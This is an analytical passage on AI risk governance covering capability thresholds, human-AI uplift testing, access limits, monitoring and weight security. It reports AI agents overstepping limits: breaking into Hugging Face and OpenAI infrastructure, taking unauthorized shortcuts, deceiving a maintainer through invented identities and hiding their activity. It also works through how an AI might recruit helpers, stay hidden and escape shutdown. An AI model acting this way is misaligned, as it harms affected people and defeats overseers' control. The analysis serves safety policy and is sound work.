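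Hiring people avoids some of these difficulties. A person who accepts an ordinary paid job doesn't need to believe in the employer's cause or know what it is. But the AI system would need money, and it would still have to decide which jobs to commission and judge whether the results were good.

An AI system also risks being reported to the authorities each time it asks a stranger for help. Suppose that 10% of the people it asks agree to help, and 2% of those who refuse report it. The formula used for a terrorist group facing the police then gives the system about an 85% chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, and about a 44% chance of finding five. The 10% and 2% are invented, and the real rates would depend on what the system asked people to do.

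One AI agent has already tried to deceive people into helping it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. The deceptive agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

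The agent made a serious attempt at two tasks that take social judgment, choosing whom to pressure and how to answer suspicion, but it didn't get past a person who examined the code. It also used a network that disguises where traffic comes from, which set off the alert that led AISI to discover the unsanctioned activity. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

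AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to Scientific American, AISI still considers this the clearest case it has seen of an agent persistently behaving in a potentially deceptive way toward a real person without being specifically instructed to.

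### Making many attempts at once

Criminals can make up for poor choices by attacking many targets cheaply, and copies of an AI system can make up for theirs by sharing what they find. In the Hugging Face attack, only one agent had to find working credentials, because it could post them for all the others. Agents also passed on their notes when their budgets ran low. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

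Using many agents works well for checkable steps, because the agents can recognize a success when one of them finds it. It is less useful for open-ended decisions, especially when the agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of success and their attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But if every attempt depends on the same belief, and that belief has a 30% chance of being true, the group's chance of success can't exceed 30%, however many agents join. Hundreds of the ExploitGym agents shared a mistaken belief about the scorer and spread it further by talking to one another.

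A developer that catches one copy of a model can also stop the others, whereas a criminal who fails against one website can move on to the next. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the whole family of research models involved. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.5% chance of attracting attention, the chance that none of them does is under 1% (0.995^1000). An AI system that can reach its goal in a few hours may gain a lot from many attempts, but one that needs to stay hidden for months would do better to make very few.

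### Following a user's goal or plan

OpenAI gave the agents their goal, so they did not have to decide what to aim for, which is one of the hardest decisions. It also gave them tools, large budgets and days to work. In this way, an innocent user can supply much of the judgment an agent lacks, and the harm then comes from how the agent pursues the goal.

The goals can be ordinary. In May, during training, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using links that it couldn't open. A few days later, another needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and started the first message board by leaving a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the agents' unauthorized shortcuts, and that its models had used such shortcuts more often as training went on.

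Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause of the July attack. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

The agents' weak judgment probably contributed to the harm in this case rather than protecting anyone from it. A person with good judgment who received an impossible assignment would eventually stop and say it was impossible. AI is still poor at open-ended decisions such as when to stop, so the agents persisted and tried increasingly drastic methods.

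Impossible tasks explain only some of this behavior. Mistakes in AISI's instructions led some agents to believe they had to go beyond the intended task to succeed, but other agents behaved similarly even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Agents pursuing a user's goal can also develop goals that nobody gave them. Many of the ExploitGym agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. Several wrote about wanting to help their "peers" or make the group more capable in general. OpenAI thinks this behavior grew out of training agents to cooperate through an official tool. The agents came to pursue the group's aims while trying to pass a test, without having decided on them in advance.

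A user can also unknowingly supply a plan. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system over a particular weekend. The company has then given the agent access, a time to act and an innocent explanation for any unusual activity. If the agent had a hidden aim, it would need much less strategy than an outsider trying to reach the same records.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The company later found that adding the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym tests by a factor of more than 100. Such behavior should therefore be much rarer in ordinary use, though users give agents far more tasks in total than a company's tests do.

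### Harm that needs no strategy

The agents caused the July 4 outage by sending more traffic than the server could handle, and none of them is known to have intended it. Similarly, an agent with access to a hospital's records could misread an instruction and delete them. It wouldn't have to choose a target, wait for the right moment or deceive anyone, and worse judgment would make such an accident more likely.

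Deliberate harm may not take much strategy either if the AI system already has the necessary access. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI, which assumes that people rely on the system and have given it such access, requires only a moderate capacity for goal-directed action and concealment. A model that already writes and installs a company's software may only have to make a harmful change that looks like its normal work, rather than plan a break-in.

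The ExploitGym agents arguably had this moderate capacity. They pursued shared projects for days, divided up the work and recovered from many technical failures. Their mistaken belief about the scorer is only weak evidence against this, because a system can pursue a goal that makes little sense well enough to do damage. But nobody relied on these agents for anything important, and they had to break into the systems they wanted to use. The same abilities would be more dangerous in a system people had already trusted with such access.

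### From a serious incident to a lasting loss of control

In a lasting loss of control, people could no longer stop or correct an AI system and would have no realistic way to regain that ability. Unless people let it keep running, the system would need computers its developers couldn't reach, a way to pay for them, and a way to counter attempts to shut it down. It would have to manage all of this for months or years.

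The longer a system has to stay hidden, the more likely it is to be discovered, because small daily risks add up. A system with a 1% chance of discovery each day would stay hidden for five days about 95% of the time, but for a year only about 2.6% of the time (0.99^365). For an even chance of staying hidden for a year, it would have to keep the daily risk below about 0.2%.

The ExploitGym agents showed little sign of preparing for opposition. When Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, one agent assumed the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another only posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked. As METR describes these cases, neither agent concluded that defenders had discovered the attack.

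The agents needed only a passing score, so they had little reason to plan beyond the test. Their behavior is therefore limited evidence about what a system would do if it had to survive to achieve its aims. Some agents continued after they lost access to Hugging Face. They compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure between July 13 and July 19, and the company then had to shut the models down.

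OpenAI could do that fairly easily because the main model was an experiment that no customer depended on. Shutting down a system that ran a power grid or a large part of a government would be much more disruptive, and officials might put it off while they looked for a replacement. Such a system could stay in operation after a serious mistake even if it wasn't especially good at hiding or planning.

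## Setting thresholds and safeguards when people fill the gap

Developers can learn a lot about the danger of an AI system acting alone by testing it by itself, because it has to supply its own judgment. To set a threshold for misuse, they also have to decide who would be using the system, because the same model might be nearly useless to a student but save a weapons scientist a year of work.

### The people behind CB-1 and CB-2

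Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Someone with that background has little of the scientific judgment the work requires, so the AI would have to supply much of it.

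CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording:

| | April 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who would use it | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs |
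| What the team would otherwise need | Not specified | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The only reason given in the policy's changelog is that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic had explained the problem more fully in its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that, on a "very literal reading" of the old wording, that model and many others already gave significant help because they made scientists more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the policy.

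Under the old wording, a model could reach CB-2 by helping a team that already had an expert, but the new wording requires it to let a team do without one. The revision also lowered the amount of harm required, which makes the threshold easier to reach in that respect.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic considers the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That fairly describes its testing, since in April Anthropic was already comparing the model with top research teams and described the threshold as a change as large as continuous access to a world-leading expert. But the new wording covers fewer kinds of help, and it took effect shortly before the release of Mythos 5, for which Anthropic found the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had announced its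 intention beforehand, so the timing is weak evidence that it changed the wording for convenience. Still, outsiders would find a threshold easier to trust if it stayed fixed as models approached it.

### What a substitution test can miss

A test of whether AI can replace an expert doesn't measure how much it helps a team that already has one. Suppose ten teams want to build a novel weapon. Two of them have a world-leading specialist and a 5% chance of success each, and the other eight have no chance. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 10% (1 − 0.95^2). An AI that doubled the two teams' chances would raise this to 19%, even if it couldn't replace a specialist. An AI that replaced the specialist but gave no other help would give all ten teams a 5% chance and raise the total to about 40%.

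Substitution is the greater danger in that example, but the result depends on how many teams already have a specialist. If eight of the ten do, the starting risk is 34%. Doubling those eight teams' chances of success raises it to 57%, while giving the other two a substitute raises it only to 40%. A substitution test therefore works best when few likely attackers have the expertise, and it could miss most of the added danger from state weapons programs.

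Anthropic's reply about ordinary productivity is a good objection to the old wording. A search engine helps a weapons scientist too, and a developer can't use a threshold that every useful tool crosses to decide when to add safeguards. Anthropic also argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if it meant the same as CB-1, though it accepted that a model with CB-1 abilities might speed up a well-placed team's work on novel weapons. It said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview would speed up people who already have expertise.

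But a developer could solve this problem by specifying how much help is too much. For example, it could set the threshold at help that doubles an expert team's chance of success or halves the time the team needs. Either effect would be hard to measure, but substitution is hard to measure too.

Anthropic's other reply is that it gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. These safeguards restrict access to biology research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Weaker models, including Opus 5, don't have these restrictions. Expanding the safeguards early makes the wording matter much less in practice, because the main protection Anthropic promises in its policy at CB-2 is to extend existing safeguards to more uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations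 with policymakers. The remaining weakness is that Anthropic chose to expand the safeguards early, and another developer using the same threshold could choose not to.

### Where OpenAI's cyber levels leave room for an operator

OpenAI has two levels for dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities. A model could reach High while a person still chooses the targets and decides what to do with the results.

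A model can reach Critical in two ways. One, as OpenAI puts it, is to find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The other, IT Brief New Zealand reports, is to invent a new way of attacking well-defended targets and carry out the whole attack, given only a broad aim by a person. In the second case, the AI must supply nearly all the judgment itself.

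OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on September 1, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That wording is looser than "without human intervention" because it still covers a model whose operator approves five steps out of a thousand.

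On the stricter reading, a model that needed those five approvals would fall short of Critical even if a competent operator could do just as much damage with it. The High level should cover that case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical. This division is sensible because outside attackers mostly get access to a model once it is deployed. During development, the main dangers are theft, malicious insiders and the AI system itself, and the last of these depends on what the AI can do without a human partner.

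OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk more broadly, as either lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or increasing their potential impact. The second part covers skilled attackers who use AI to do more. The levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change, because the company said in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

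### Testing people and AI together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm. It argues that most safety evaluations test the AI alone or ask people to grade its answers. Red teaming often ends once the model produces something harmful, and rarely shows what the same person could have done with a search engine.

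They recommend giving the same task to people with ordinary tools, to the AI alone, and to people using the AI. If H is how well people do alone, A is how well the AI does alone, and C is how well they do in combination, then

uplift = C/H, and synergy = C/max(H, A).

An uplift above 1 means the AI helped the person. A synergy above 1 means the person and the AI together did better than either alone, so the person contributed something the AI lacked. If synergy is well above 1, a test of the AI alone would understate the danger from misuse. If the two together only match the AI, the person may just be passing on its answers.

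Anthropic's April trial of virology instructions tested biologists with AI, biologists without it, and the AI alone. Anthropic reports that the twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, so there was uplift. But the biologists using Mythos Preview got an average of 13.7 of the 18 critical points right, against 14.0 for the AI alone, so the synergy, the ratio of those two scores, was about 0.98.

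People who knew more about the subject might have added more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying conditions such as participants' practice with the model, the software around it, and chances to use it repeatedly. To study the judgment bottleneck, researchers should also vary participants' expertise. The numbers below are invented to show why:

| Participants | Success alone | AI alone | Success with AI | Uplift | Synergy |
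|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Trained biologists from another field | 5% | 10% | 15% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Specialists | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2 | 2 |

A developer who tested only the AI would find a 10% success rate and miss the 60% that specialists can reach with it. A developer who measured uplift only as a ratio would worry most about novices, although the AI adds 30 percentage points to specialists' success rate and only 9 to novices'. Developers should therefore report the absolute gain as well as the ratio.

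The uplift ratio for the same improvement can vary widely depending on what researchers count. This casts doubt on one reason Vaccaro and colleagues give for favoring the ratio, which is that having no units makes different tasks comparable. Suppose AI help raises the number of critical points a person gets right from 12 to 15 out of 18. The uplift in points is 1.25. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the work, the chance of a flawless result rises from about 0.07% to 3.8%, an uplift of more than 50.

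The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that people have gained a new ability, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If none of 20 novices succeeds without AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence limit.

CB-2 calls for another comparison, between a team that uses Anthropic's model but lacks a world-leading specialist and a team that has the specialist but only 2023 AI. In the crop-protection exercise, both kinds of team used the new model. If the model helps specialists at all, the generalists had a harder time matching them than if the specialists had worked without it. The generalists' strong results are therefore stronger evidence that the model can substitute for a specialist than they first appear. To learn how much the model helps existing experts, Anthropic would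 also need to test specialists working without it.

Sample size is a serious obstacle. Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives about 76 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 715 to detect a doubling. The novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 or 77 people per group, so it was about the right size to detect a fivefold uplift but far too small to detect a doubling.

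A doubling could matter a lot when the users are experts. But if there are only hundreds of world-leading specialists, no trial could recruit 715 of them for each group. Researchers would have to use tasks on which specialists succeed more often, give each person several tasks, or measure the time saved. They should also not treat an inconclusive result as evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers must show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance.

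Researchers can't ask people to build real weapons, so they use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining at least a quarter of the variation in results. A substitute could pass this check and still leave out the larger decisions an attacker would face. The novice trial also left out those decisions.

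Large trials can also take months while new models keep appearing. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This could work well for labor but is riskier for judgment, because most benchmarks measure checkable work and a model could get better at rejecting bad plans without its scores changing much.

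### Limiting access

Access limits let a developer offer an ability to only some people. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people and organizations Anthropic has vetted can access Mythos 5.1 directly. OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers doing authorized security work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

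These limits stop some legitimate work. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless cyber requests. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, but a small software company without approved access can't yet use the model to look for similar flaws in its own products. Vetting also favors people at well-known institutions over independent researchers, who may be just as careful but find it harder to prove.

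If people can supply the judgment AI lacks, developers shouldn't treat expertise as a sign of safety. A virologist has more legitimate uses for an unrestricted model than a student does, but is also better able to misuse it. Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher linked to the anthrax attacks, would probably have passed a check of his credentials. Developers therefore need to monitor what approved users do as well as check who they are. For instance, they could limit each project to the areas of biology it needs, and require a second person's approval before unlocking the most dangerous work. These safeguards would delay honest laboratories, especially when their research changes direction unexpectedly.

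### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch people who pass the vetting or get around the filters. It has to cover more than single requests, because an attacker with good judgment can break a plan into tasks that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did. A monitor that connects requests over several weeks has a better chance of detecting the plan.

This requires keeping more information about users. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had completed an internal study on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Keeping records for longer could expose a law firm's confidential documents or a company's unpublished research if someone stole or misused the records. It also makes reviewers more likely to read a legitimate user's work because it resembles an attack.

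Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If every task needs 20% more computing, the same hardware can do about 17% less work, which could lead to higher prices or longer waits for users.

But monitoring has an advantage over access limits because it can also help against AI acting alone. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the incident added urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring and containment throughout training.

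### Releasing or losing the model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't monitor how these people use it, ban them or add a filter. Some attackers already run openly available models themselves.

Anthropic's policy covers the theft of model weights but sets no rule for deliberately publishing them. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft. At CB-2, it recommends protection even against well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to meet them on its own.

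This progression is better suited to testing whether a model can replace an expert than to judging how much it could help one. A state program that already employs the right scientists could gain a lot from a model that falls short of CB-2, and it is also among the attackers most capable of stealing one. Developers should therefore base their security on how much the model would help the most capable likely thief, even if that means stronger protection before the model can replace an expert.

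Deliberately releasing a model's weights calls for the most demanding test, because the developer can't take them back. Researchers should test what skilled people can do with the model after removing any safeguards that a user could remove. They should also consider what people could do later by combining it with better systems. A model that can do an attack's technical work but plans poorly might become much more dangerous when a later model can plan for it.

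Withholding a model's weights has drawbacks for legitimate users. Hospitals may want to process patient records on their own computers, and scientists need to examine a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. Users with their own copy also don't depend on a company's decisions. When Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models in June 2026, even customers who had used them responsibly lost access. A developer could reduce these drawbacks by publishing a less capable model, or by letting approved researchers study the full one on secured computers.

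### Why waiting for better AI judgment would be too late

Intelligence services and established criminals already have much of the judgment they need, so the danger from them grows as soon as AI supplies more labor. Suppose AI labor raises the number of successful attacks from 10 to 30 a year, and AI matches the attackers' judgment three years later. A government that waits until then to start building safeguards will have allowed 60 additional attacks, or 80 if the safeguards take another year to build.

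Developers may also get little warning. On August 18, OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary that Astra might be Critical, and two weeks later it concluded that the model had reached that level. Vetting thousands of security researchers or protecting weights from a foreign government takes much longer than two weeks.

The same problem arises when the dangerous user runs the company. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even their own chief executive's ability to get around internal rules on AI use, but it ties this recommendation to a threshold for automated research. AI would reach that threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff. A chief executive who wanted to build hidden loyalties into a model could benefit well before then, because even AI that did only part of the work would reduce the number of employees who had to know about the plan.

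Acting on every improvement in AI labor would also be a mistake. Models help with so much ordinary work that the strictest controls would affect millions of people, often to stop attacks that few would attempt. Developers can instead match each safeguard to the people who could use the new ability. If a model gets better at finding software flaws, developers should assume skilled attackers can use that ability immediately. If it gets better only at routine laboratory planning, they could first restrict the most dangerous biology and test whether novices can now complete work they couldn't before.
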